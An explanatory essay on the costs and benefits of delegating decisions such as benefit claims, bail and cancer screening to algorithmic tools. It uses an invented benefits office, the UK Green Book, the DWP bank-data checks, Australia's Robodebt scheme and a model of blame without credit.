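The same problem occurs in medicine and lending. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to examine further. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), lenders that test a credit model only on approved applicants misjudge how accurate and fair it is for all applicants.

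The best-known attempt to get around the problem is a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges may jail people partly for reasons missing from the record, such as something they noticed in court, so jailed defendants, if released, might not have behaved like released defendants with the same record.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the study instead relied on cases being assigned to judges at random and on some judges being more lenient than others. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' releases show how some of the people jailed by the strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

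"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the paper's algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, estimated from New York City bail decisions that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm where those mistakes occur gave better results than the existing system. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the result of replacing judges in every case depended on how one valued crime against jail. They also describe a study by Angelova and colleagues in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making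 good use of facts it did not have.

The Wisconsin result points in the opposite direction from Kleinberg's, but the two studies examined different tools. Kleinberg's team built a machine-learning model and simulated its use, while the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points score already used in courts. We can't infer much from either result about how a different tool would perform in a benefits office.

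If the person deciding had information that the algorithm lacked, researchers may be able to establish only a range for the tool's performance, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does for some ways of measuring loss. Getting a single figure requires assuming, roughly, that among people with the same record, the decision to release was unrelated to how they would behave.

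A benefits office can check its mistakes more easily than a court can, because a claimant's entitlement can still be checked after a refusal. The office could pick 500 refused claims at random, investigate them thoroughly and run the tool on them as well. If each investigation cost five times as much as an ordinary decision, the exercise would cost £100,000. If 18% of the officers' refusals were wrong, as in the invented office, the sample would give an estimated error rate of between about 15% and 22%.

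### Errors that arrive together

Expected cost is an average, so it comes out the same whether errors are spread evenly or all happen at once. If the tool's wrongful refusals are independent of each other, it refuses about 4,800 entitled people a year, rarely more than 130 above or below that. Suppose instead that it wrongly refuses 4% of entitled people in most years, but one year in twenty a fault in the payroll data pushes this to 44%. The average is still 6% and the expected cost still £19.60 a case. In the bad year, though, the tool wrongly refuses 35,200 people and costs the office £8.04 million, more than the officers would.

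If a surge in appeals raised the office's cost per wrongful refusal to £600, the bad year would cost £22 million, but the long-run average would rise only to about £2.7 million a year. The tool would still look cheap by that average.

The cost of each error can also depend on how many decisions the tool makes. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) points out that an organisation's mistakes get more attention as it becomes more prominent. Accuracy may fall too, because a widely used tool has to handle stranger cases and gives people more reason to game it. Penalties can also come late. YouTube's software placed adverts next to hate videos, and the company faced the consequences of many past errors when the advertisers noticed.

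Errors can multiply when a tool learns from earlier ones. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how seeing past cases affects a language model's decision on a new one. On 65 borderline public-policy cases, marking the past cases as approved rather than denied raised the model's approvals by 11.5 percentage points, with a wide uncertainty range of about 2 to 21 points. The markings made almost no difference on cases the model always denied. An office that gave its tool a file of old decisions could therefore carry its officers' wrongful refusals over into new borderline claims, where a person's review would be most useful.

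### Disasters that an average hides

Some failures are too rare to show up in the error rates. For example, fraudsters might find a weakness in the tool and draw £10 million before anyone notices. If this happened once in ten million claims, it would add £1 to the expected cost of each claim, and the tool would still be far cheaper than the officers.

But nobody knows whether the true figure is one in ten million. When something has not happened in *n* independent cases, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. After a year of 100,000 claims without a disaster, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would add £300 to the expected cost of each claim. To be confident that the risk did not cancel the £48.40 saving, the office would need around 620,000 claims without a disaster, which would take more than six years. Officers can be fooled too, but a gang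 would have to fool many of them to steal as much.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A cautious one is to compare the options by their worst cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out when a judge should follow the risk score if the score must do better than the judge even on the least favourable reading of the data. They found that the judge should almost never follow it, except for people with high scores on several risks at once, and the improvement there was tiny.

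This rule favours whatever the organisation does already. Replacing a person with the tool requires strong evidence but keeping the person requires none, even though the invented office's officers wrongly refuse 4,000 people a year. A compromise is to go by expected cost but rule out any option with too high a risk of a very bad year. For example, the office might reject any tool with more than a 1% chance of wrongly refusing over 10,000 people in a year. The tool with the faulty payroll data would fail that test at £19.60 a case, unless the office could detect the fault early enough to stop the refusals.

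## Listing who gains and who loses

The invented office saves £4.84 million a year by handing its decisions to the tool, but that figure covers only the office's own costs and benefits. To judge whether the change is worthwhile overall, an analyst has to work out who else it affects, how much they gain or lose, and whether to count them.

### Cost-benefit analysis in brief

*Cost-benefit analysis* compares options for society as a whole. The analyst lists what an option would change, prices each change and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which its departments must follow for significant public spending, tells analysts to look beyond the organisation making the proposal to other public bodies, businesses, households and charities. Analysts compare each option with carrying on as before, which in the invented office means officers deciding every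 claim.

People generally prefer benefits sooner, so later amounts count for less. At the Green Book's usual rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 in five years counts as £842 today.

If the total is positive, the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The test doesn't require them to pay this compensation, and the total doesn't show who would be owed it.

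### A column for each group

Krutilla (2005), in *Using the Kaldor-Hicks tableau format for cost-benefit analysis and policy evaluation*, describes a table that tracks who gains and who loses. Each group has a column and each effect has a row. The bottom of each column shows that group's net gain or loss, and the bottom right-hand corner shows the same total as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

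This is the table for the invented office, in millions of pounds a year:

| Effect of handing over | Office | Entitled claimants | People wrongly paid | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper handling | +3.80 | | | +3.80 |
| 1,200 fewer wrongful payments | +1.20 | | −1.20 | 0 |
| Reopening 800 more wrongful refusals | −0.16 | | | −0.16 |
| Harm from 800 more wrongful refusals | | −1.20 | | −1.20 |
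| Total | +4.84 | −1.20 | −1.20 | +2.44 |

The harm is £1,500 for each refusal. This covers problems such as debts, missed rent and worry that remain after the office has corrected the mistake and paid the arrears. The amounts in the office's column ultimately fall to taxpayers, or to whoever would benefit if the government spent the money on something else.

The second row adds up to zero because a wrongful payment uses up no resources. It moves £1,000 from the office to someone else, and stopping it keeps the £1,000 with the office. Economists call such a payment a *transfer*. Handling costs are different, because an hour that an officer spends on a claim can't be spent on anything else.

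Analysts can leave transfers out of the total without changing the net gain, but the ratio of benefits to costs will change. If the analyst enters the £1.2 million transfer on both sides, the benefits are £5 million and the costs £2.56 million, a ratio of 1.95. Without it, the benefits are £3.8 million and the costs £1.36 million, a ratio of 2.79. The Green Book warns about this effect and requires analysts to include transfers when they study who ends up better or worse off.

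A single column can combine one subgroup's gains with another's losses. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook begins by listing a system's costs and benefits for different subgroups. Suppose 10,000 of the invented office's entitled claimants have irregular work. Officers refuse 5% of both these claimants and the other 70,000, while the tool refuses 20% of the irregular workers and 4% of the others. The tool then wrongly refuses 1,500 more irregular workers and 700 fewer of the others than officers do. The column still totals −£1.2 million, made up of a £2.25 million loss for irregular workers and a £1.05 million gain for the others.

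### Whose gains and losses count

A person has *standing* in an analysis if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, borrowed the term from law, where people need standing to bring a case. They complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits to count, and named foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as difficult cases.

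They also described several ways of giving people standing. People can take part in the decision, or an analyst can count their preferences. If they can't express preferences, the analyst can count their welfare instead, or someone they did not choose can represent them. In a benefits office, claimants might help pick the tool or answer a survey about how much they mind waiting. An analyst might estimate the harm to a baby whose mother loses her benefit, and a charity might speak for homeless people.

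Analysts often don't state whose gains and losses they count, known as standing, and this can hide mistakes. Dobes (2019), in *Defining Regional "Standing" for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, gives the example of the business case for Canberra's tram, which counted extra income tax as a benefit to the Australian Capital Territory, although income tax goes to the national government. Dobes also says most consultants in Australia use whichever definition of standing their clients prefer.

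The Green Book counts costs and benefits to UK residents, which leaves out visitors and people who might move to the country later. Analysts may make exceptions, such as for soldiers posted overseas.

### Whether to count people who were wrongly paid

Everyone in the table has standing, and the net gain is £2.44 million. If the people who were wrongly paid are not counted, the net gain rises to £3.64 million. Each total is a *full account*, meaning it includes the costs and benefits to all stakeholders who are counted, but the two totals cover different people.

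One argument for leaving fraudsters out of the count is that they had no right to the money. Zerbe, in a 1991 *Comment* on the debate that Whittington and MacRae started, argued that questions about standing are questions about rights. Dobes notes that analysts by convention don't count what people gain from illegitimate behaviour. If they did, stopping a £1 million fraud would have no net benefit, because the fraudster's loss would cancel the government's gain, and the investigation would count only as a cost. For a similar reason, the UK government recommends treating fraud as a one-sided transfer, with a cost to the public and no matching gain.

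But some wrongful payments are honest mistakes. An officer may misread a payslip, and the family may spend the extra money on food without realising anything is wrong. The Green Book treats overpayments made in error as ordinary transfers, so the family's side counts too. If a third of the 1,200 payments were mistakes of this kind, the net gain would be £3.24 million.

Analysts often don't know why someone was overpaid. The Green Book tells them to assume fraud unless they have strong evidence of error. This guards against underestimating fraud, but it also makes a tool look better the more people it refuses.

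In the invented office, the tool comes out ahead whether or not the people wrongly paid are counted. If it cost between £26.40 and £38.40 a case to run, which is possible if it still needed a lot of staff time, handing over would be worthwhile only if those people were not counted. An office in that position should publish both totals.

### Finding the people affected

Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, use four criteria to identify stakeholders:

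- *Harm* is how badly the project could damage their interests.
- *Urgency* is how soon their claims need attention.
- *Legitimacy* is influence that seems justified even to the people it affects.
- *Power* is the ability to impose their will on others.

Jauhar and colleagues cite a rule from management research that anyone who meets two or more of the criteria is an important stakeholder. A manager in the benefits office has power and legitimacy. A claimant whose rent is due on Friday meets the criteria of harm and urgency. But someone who never applies because the online form is too confusing may meet only the harm criterion, since nobody in the office knows they exist. The rule is a reasonable way to decide whom to invite to a meeting, but a poor way to decide whose interests count, because it can drop people for having no influence. Jauhar and colleagues accept that the classifications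 are subjective and that project managers have the authority to make them.

A more systematic search would start from the harms. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, use a grid with stakeholders along one side, possible faults in the system along the other, and the likely harms in the cells. They pay particular attention to *passive stakeholders*, who are affected by a system but have no part in building or running it. The harms they list include lost money and opportunities, worse service for some groups, loss of privacy, demeaning stereotypes and damage to society at large. When they tried the method on disease diagnosis and hiring, people expected different harms in each, so a benefits office shouldn't simply copy another field's grid.

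The harm can also spread beyond the individual, because AI systems affect neighbourhoods and communities too (Kaminski and Malgieri, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*). If many people on one estate lose their benefits in the same month, demand at the local food bank will rise.

### Three groups the table leaves out

**People who never apply.** If the tool's reputation deters 500 entitled people from applying, and each would have received £1,000, they lose £500,000 and the office saves the same amount. The office's column improves to £5.34 million and the entitled claimants' column worsens to −£1.7 million, but the total stays the same. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would miss this shift unless it also priced the hardship that follows.

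**Officers.** If an officer costs £40,000 a year, the £3.8 million saved on handling equals the cost of 95 officers, some of whom may not find other work. If all 95 did badly and each lost about £75,000 (roughly the $100,000 that Masur and Posner suggested as a possible cost of unemployment), the total loss would be £7.1 million, or about two years of the £3.64 million net gain. That would matter a great deal if the office expected to replace the tool after three years, but much less if it kept the tool for ten. Officers who stay may also lose skill because they decide fewer claims, which would make it harder for them to find another job and for the office to cope when the tool breaks down.

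**People who wait.** The tool pays 75,200 entitled people a year. If it pays them four weeks sooner, and each week is worth £5 to them, they gain about £1.5 million. The entitled claimants' column then changes from a £1.2 million loss to a £0.3 million gain. The 800 extra people wrongly refused gain nothing from faster payment, so the office should list them in a separate column.

### Pricing effects that are not money

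The £5 a week is invented, and so is the £1,500 for a wrongful refusal. A real office would have to estimate them.

Market prices are the best place to start. If a claimant borrows to pay the rent, the interest is a cost the office can look up. Analysts can also infer prices from what people do, a method called *revealed preference*. For example, they estimate the value of a park from the prices of nearby houses. The fees people pay for short-term loans might similarly indicate how much they value getting money a month earlier, although some people can't get a loan at any price.

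Another method, *stated preference*, is to ask people what they would pay. The Green Book allows this only when good evidence from behaviour is unavailable, because people's answers are often biased or inconsistent. It works especially badly for benefit claimants, because someone with £20 in the bank can't offer £500 to avoid a wrongful refusal, however much harm it would do. Asking how much compensation they would want could produce a far higher figure.

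Britain's official value of time is based on what travellers would pay for a shorter journey or accept for a longer one. That value might suit an hour a claimant spends on the phone to the office. A month waiting for a decision is different, because the claimant can still work or look after children in that time but has less money to live on.

For health, the usual measure is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which combines how long people live with how healthy they are. Using it requires knowing how much a refusal worsened someone's health, and a count of deaths during appeals doesn't measure that. The official values are also averages from representative population samples, and the UK government says they are not meant for emergencies.

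In *wellbeing valuation*, researchers ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, instead of asking them to name a price, and use statistics to find out how much events such as unemployment change the rating. A *WELLBY* is a one-point change for one person for one year. If a WELLBY were worth £15,000, a wrongful refusal that lowered someone's satisfaction by one point for six months would cost £7,500, five times the figure in the invented office.

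The tool's net gain falls to zero when a wrongful refusal costs the claimant £6,050, or £4,550 if the analysis also counts the people wrongly paid. A higher cost turns the gain into a loss. Analysts call this threshold a *switching value*. Judging whether the true cost is above or below £6,050 is often easier than estimating it exactly. An appeal that takes two weeks probably costs less, and an eviction probably costs more.

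Some effects may have no sensible price. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects that the method makes people compare things that nobody has experience of comparing. Putting a price on keeping a bank account private from the benefits office would require such a comparison. Under the Green Book, analysts can measure such effects in units other than money or describe them in words. That is better than inventing a price, but a reader may easily overlook a sentence about privacy next to a saving of £4.84 million.

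### Analyses published before a tool is adopted

Published tables of each group's gains and losses, drawn up before an organisation adopted a tool, are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and start planning how to use it before deciding whether to. Impact assessments are more common, but some score a tool's risks to determine which safeguards it needs, without adding up gains and losses.

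A British assessment comes fairly close. In 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wanted banks to search their customers' accounts for signs that benefit recipients were breaking the rules, such as having too much in savings or using the account abroad for more than four weeks. The banks would pass on the matches, and staff would investigate them before deciding anything. DWP's *Third Party Data Gathering* (2023) estimates the effects over ten years:

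| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | £360 million | £310 million to £410 million |
| Savings | £2,930 million | £2,490 million to £3,370 million |
| Net benefit | £2,570 million | £2,070 million to £3,060 million |

Most of the costs are for the department's staff, and the savings are benefit payments it would no longer make. The banks' costs are missing because the department planned to estimate them later. The assessment describes some effects on claimants in words. For example, it says catching errors sooner would leave people with less debt to repay.

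The department calls the result a net present *social* value, but it leaves out the losses to people who no longer receive the money. Under the Green Book's current rules, which came later, those losses would cancel out the savings from correcting honest mistakes. If honest mistakes accounted for a third of the savings, the net benefit would be about £1.6 billion. It would fall to zero only if they accounted for about 88%.

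The harm to innocent people is missing too. The charity Child Poverty Action Group warned in its *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Briefing for MPs* (2025) that more innocent families would face investigation, and that stopping their benefits meanwhile could leave them destitute. In a 2015 trial at one high-street bank, about 24,000 of 541,000 customers on certain benefits (4.5%) appeared to be at risk of breaking the savings rule. To fill in the claimants' column, the department would need to know how many such people were innocent and how many lost payments during the investigation.

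About 1.7 million wrongful suspensions over ten years would cancel the net benefit, using the invented office's figure of £1,500 each. So the scheme would probably pass a full analysis unless the harm to each person was much greater. But the assessment contains no figure for claimants' representatives to dispute.

The bank checks went ahead as part of a wider law on fraud and error. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the government's impact assessments, noted that the department still had to provide an estimate of the checks' cost to businesses. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's reply in January 2026 that the department would update its assessment within 12 months of the law's passage.

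While Parliament was considering the law, Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025), two civil liberties and justice campaign groups, described an amendment under which an independent reviewer would also look for unintended harm to benefit recipients. This could help to list what claimants lose, but only after the checks had begun.

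## When the organisation's account differs from the full account

The invented office's tool has a net benefit on both the organisation's account and the full account. But the office would have bought it for its own saving of £4.84 million a year, and it would keep saving money well past the point where the tool's total costs to everyone exceeded its total benefits.

The full account shows a net loss once the tool wrongly refuses more than about 7.8% of entitled people, but the office's own account shows one only above 36.25%. Between those rates, an office that relies on its own account will hand over decisions it ought to keep. At 20%, for example, the office would save £2.6 million a year, while claimants would lose £18 million.

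An organisation can also delegate too little. If its staff are blamed for a tool's errors and nobody notices the errors the tool prevents, the organisation may turn it down even when it would leave most people better off.

### Errors that never come back

The £200 the office counts for a wrongful refusal is the cost of reopening the case, which it pays only if the claimant appeals. If one in four appeals and the others each go without a benefit worth £1,000, the office would spend an average of £50 per wrongful refusal on reopening cases and keep £750 in unpaid benefit, a profit of £700. The tool's 800 extra wrongful refusals would then add £560,000 a year to the office's savings instead of reducing them by £160,000. The office would lose money on wrongful refusals only if more than five in six of these claimants appealed.

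Nobody has to intend this. A manager who sees spending fall and few appeals come in may reasonably think the tool is working well.

### Robodebt's savings and costs

Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records showed what an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. The software spread that sum evenly across the period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the financial year. If her employer reported the money as pay for the whole year, the software would record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported no income.

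The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how this came about. Self Employed Australia, an advocacy group, has published extracts from its report as *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Before the scheme, officers examined the file and could ask employers for information before deciding that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. If they did not, the system raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

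Results from the pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong. The people running the scheme went ahead anyway and judged its success by the number of reviews and the amount saved.

The government expected savings of A$4.7 billion and got A$406 million, according to the news agency AAP. The Royal Commission estimated that running the scheme and then unwinding it cost about A$971 million, according to the Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The figures for the unlawful debts come from Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Some of these amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

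| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings the government expected | 4,700 |
| Savings it got | 406 |
| Cost of running and unwinding the scheme | 971 |
| Debts it unlawfully claimed, from about 433,000 people | at least 1,763 |
| Money it collected on those debts, from about 381,000 people | 751 |
| Money it returned | 746 |
| Compensation it paid in 2022 | 112 |
| Further compensation the court approved in 2026 | 475 |

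Almost nine in ten people who received these demands paid something, on average nearly A$2,000 each. Some may have been overpaid, but income averaging could not establish that.

By the Royal Commission's figures, the government lost about A$565 million. The 2026 settlement adds up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs, which brings the loss on the government's own account to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a much higher cost of more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, and most of it is money the government had no legal basis to claim.

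The costs came too late to affect the decision. In 2016 senior managers were telling the minister about record numbers of reviews, and their briefings left out the problems staff had raised.

These figures leave out the harm to recipients. Some people went without food. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It did not try to put a dollar value on the wider harm, and Beach wrote that no sum of money could be adequate. But harm worth only about A$940 to each of the 433,000 people would have cancelled the savings, even if the scheme had cost nothing to run.

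Recipients complained and some won, but the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal rulings against income averaging and legal advice that it was unlawful. When it lost a tribunal case, it gave up only that debt, about A$4,000 on average, while other recipients kept paying. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first settlement, Murphy (2021) noted that many recipients were vulnerable and badly placed to challenge a debt. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials in two departments withheld information that might have ended the scheme.

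### A ledger that only the operator fills in

Robodebt's planners counted what the government would save and gave little thought to what recipients would lose. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn of the same omission in systems built on language models. Their framework takes the value a system delivers and subtracts the costs of operation, retries and human review, plus the expected cost of failures. If the operator enters only its own losses from a failure, such as refunds and fines, the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. The system can then look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no claim to compensation.

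In the invented office, the tool's 4,800 wrongful refusals do £8.16 million of damage a year. The office's ledger would show £960,000 of it.

Abbas and colleagues want the loss figure to cover everyone a failure affects. When a harm falls on people who never accepted the risk, or its price is only a guess, they would limit its probability instead of pricing it, and they would apply the limit to each affected group separately. They would probably distrust the £1,500 that the invented office's analyst assigns to a wrongful refusal.

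Some savings are just work moved to someone else. Under Robodebt, officers no longer had to chase employers for records, so recipients had to look for old payslips instead. If each of the 433,000 people spent ten hours on this, that would be 4.3 million hours, or more than 2,000 people working full time for a year.

The framework is conceptual, and Abbas and colleagues have not tested it on a real system. They acknowledge that the operator gains from low loss figures and generous limits, so they want regulators, independent auditors or the affected communities to help set both. They say the operator should at least publish the figures and its reasons for them.

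### Blame without credit

Where people can easily trace errors back to a tool, an organisation may delegate too little. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, begins with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison in which its taxis were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and about a year later GM stopped investing in self-driving taxis.

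Lehner and Yeo call this a *counterfactual miss*, a bad result that would not have happened if a person had made the decision. The Cruise case isn't a pure example, because the company made the safety comparison itself and California's regulator also accused it of misrepresenting safety information.

Their main example is a clinic where AI helps clinicians find cancer on scans. They sort patients by whether they have cancer, what the clinician concludes with the AI, and what the same clinician would have concluded alone. This produces eight groups, which they call the *counterfactual outcomes matrix*. The numbers are illustrative:

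| Patient | With the AI | Without it | Patients per 1,000 | Value of the outcome | Extra credit or blame | Chance anyone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Found | Found | 135 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Cancer | Found | Missed | 25 | 2 | 5 | 1% |
| Cancer | Missed | Found | 10 | −10 | −30 | 80% |
| Cancer | Missed | Missed | 30 | −10 | 0 | – |
| No cancer | False alarm | False alarm | 90 | −1 | 0 | – |
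| No cancer | False alarm | All clear | 70 | −1 | −2 | 10% |
| No cancer | All clear | False alarm | 90 | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| No cancer | All clear | All clear | 550 | 1 | 0 | – |

With the AI, the clinician finds 160 of the 200 cancers instead of 145 and raises 160 false alarms instead of 180. Weighting the value of each outcome by the share of patients who have it gives an average of 0.400 per patient with the AI and 0.180 without it.

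The AI's effect leads to blame or credit only if somebody works out what the clinician would have done alone. Clinics routinely review missed cancers, so Lehner and Yeo assume an 80% chance that a review will expose a miss caused by the AI. Clinics have little reason to review correct diagnoses, so they assume a 1% chance that a review will identify a cancer found because of the AI. Per 1,000 patients, the ten extra misses lead to blame eight times, while the 25 extra finds lead to credit about 0.25 times, or once in every 4,000 patients.

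Multiplying each group's share by the blame or credit and by the chance that anyone notices gives −0.248, nearly all of it from the missed cancers. The clinic's total with the AI is therefore 0.400 − 0.248 = 0.152, which is less than the 0.180 it gets without it. A clinic that followed its own interests would turn down the AI.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the penalty for a missed cancer were 26 instead of 30, the clinic would be better off with the AI. The example also assumes that one patient in five has cancer. If error rates stayed the same but fewer than about 11% of patients had cancer, as is normal in screening, the clinic would gain from using the AI.

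Lehner and Yeo treat the 0.400 as a measure of benefit to patients, but they set the values from the clinic's side. A correct all-clear is worth 1 because the clinic earns its fee and has no follow-up to do. A missed cancer counts as a loss of 10 because of malpractice suits and insurance. They don't account for patients separately. Patients as a group would gain in this example whatever the values, because the AI reduces both kinds of error. But a separate account would also list the ten people per 1,000 whose cancer the clinician would have found without the AI, and would treat a malpractice payment as a transfer.

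Reviewers may exaggerate the AI's part in a mistake, because a tumour looks obvious once they know where it is. Lehner and Yeo describe an older lawsuit, with no AI involved, over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. Although expert witnesses argued that the cancer was visible only in hindsight, the plaintiff won more than $800,000.

### Dividing the work differently

Lehner and Yeo then simulated several ways of dividing the work, with an AI slightly more accurate than the clinician. They also varied how often the two disagreed while keeping each one's accuracy fixed. In this table, zero is the clinician working alone:

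| Who does what | Outcomes | Clinic's total after blame |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician accepts every AI result | About 0.041 | Negative, and worse the more the two disagree |
| The AI settles the 65% or so of cases it is confident about | Up to 0.078 | Most negative where outcomes are best |
| The AI settles only confident positives, and the clinician reads the rest alone | Up to 0.066 | Positive |
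| As above, but the clinician sees the AI's advice and explanation on the rest | Better still | Lower, and can turn negative |
| As above, with half the penalty for a missed cancer | Unchanged | Positive |
| The clinician decides first and consults the AI when unsure, with half the penalty | Positive | Positive, before the cost of extra work |

When the AI and the clinician make different mistakes, a good division of labour can correct more of them, but it also creates more errors that the clinician alone would have avoided. Letting the AI decide only the scans it confidently calls positive removes this conflict, because a clinician reads every scan on which the AI might have missed a cancer. Much of the benefit remains, with outcomes 61% better than the AI's alone.

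Adding explanations improves the decisions but brings back the blame, because an explanation sometimes persuades the clinician to accept a wrong all-clear, the error that leads to reviews and lawsuits. Halving the penalty solves this. The argument for halving it is that a clinician who reads an explanation has not simply deferred to the AI. Lehner and Yeo doubt that reviewers would accept this argument, because reviewers would still conclude that she should have relied on the AI less.

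Letting the AI settle only confident positives works because missing a cancer is both the error the clinic is blamed for most and the one that harms patients most. In a benefits office, the most blamed error may not be the most harmful. Auditors look for wrongful payments, while wrongful refusals often come to light only if people appeal. An office that mainly wanted to avoid blame could let the tool settle the refusals it is confident about and keep the payments for its officers, which is the reverse of what claimants need.

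### Making the organisation pay

An organisation that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid it. If the invented office had to pay £1,500 to everyone it wrongly refused, whether a person or the tool made the mistake, it would still save £3.64 million a year with the tool. But it would no longer want the tool if the tool wrongly refused more than about 8.7% of entitled people. That is close to 7.8%, the rate above which the tool's costs outweigh its benefits in the full account.

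Making the office liable only for the tool's errors would cause the opposite mistake. The office would pay £7.2 million for the tool's 4,800 wrongful refusals and nothing for the officers' 4,000. Its saving of £4.84 million would become a loss of £2.36 million, so it would keep the officers even though the tool is better for all parties combined.

The payment also has to reflect how many people claim it. If only one in four does, a payment of £1,500 costs the office an average of £375 for each wrongful refusal. To raise that average to £1,500, the office would have to pay £6,000 per claim, four times what each person lost.

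Proving fault is another obstacle, and few people harmed by a faulty tool will have a public inquiry to find their evidence. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered much more evidence, and the recipients' lawyers added a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof of recklessness or malice, and even a catastrophic mistake is not enough (The New Daily, 2025). The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the first amount.

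Compensation can also be slow and incomplete. The Royal Commission thought a general compensation scheme was not feasible because people had suffered such different harms. The 2026 settlement lets people choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individual assessments will probably not start until mid-2028, more than eight years after Robodebt ended. About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected registered for a share.

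When a public body pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers instead of the people who chose the tool. The New Daily reported that Beach criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

*Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026), a commentary for the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, calls for enforceable accountability that extends to tools agencies buy from vendors. In one of Sill's examples, a system wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious, which delays the money while staff review the case. An applicant who is eventually paid may find little to sue over, however much the delay hurt.

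### Publishing the figures

Publishing an account is cheaper than going to court, and an organisation can do it before anyone gets hurt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document the assumptions behind their expected savings and give them to the finance department to test. It also recommended letting independent experts examine algorithms and considering a body to audit automated decisions. Publishing the pilot's results alongside the savings target would have made the target much harder for the government to defend. But officials who withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman might have withheld the pilot's results too, so outsiders need the power to check.

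Published figures can also reduce undeserved blame. In the clinic example, the AI would be worth using if people learned of about a quarter of the extra cancers it helped find.

Lehner and Yeo discuss a similar problem with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending despite concerns about its accuracy. If a more accurate score replaced it, journalists could look up a parolee who committed a serious crime and find that COMPAS would have advised against parole. Nobody would notice the crimes prevented when the new score kept someone in prison whom COMPAS would have recommended for parole. Lehner and Yeo suggest giving parole boards both scores, so that COMPAS's mistakes also come to light. A benefits office could do something similar by having officers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's answer, then publishing both the officers' and the tool's errors.

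### The person nearest the error

When an automated system fails, an employee sometimes takes the blame and the organisation escapes most of the consequences. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and whoever chose it.

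The clinician in Lehner and Yeo's example is in this position. Medical ethics require her to make the final judgment, so reviewers may reprimand her for deferring to the AI if they find she would have caught the cancer alone. The clinic decided to use the AI, but the review is about her conduct.

In the invented office, officers have time to check only one in ten of the refusals they sign. If a newspaper finds a wrongful refusal, the officer who signed it probably never looked at the file. Disciplining that officer puts little burden on the office and gives the manager who set the workload no reason to change it.

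Blaming the nearest person can lead an organisation to rely on automated tools too much or too little. Managers whose staff absorb the blame have less reason to be careful about what they hand over. Staff who expect to be blamed have a reason to resist even a good tool, but they may sign whatever it produces if they are more likely to face questions for overruling it than for following it.

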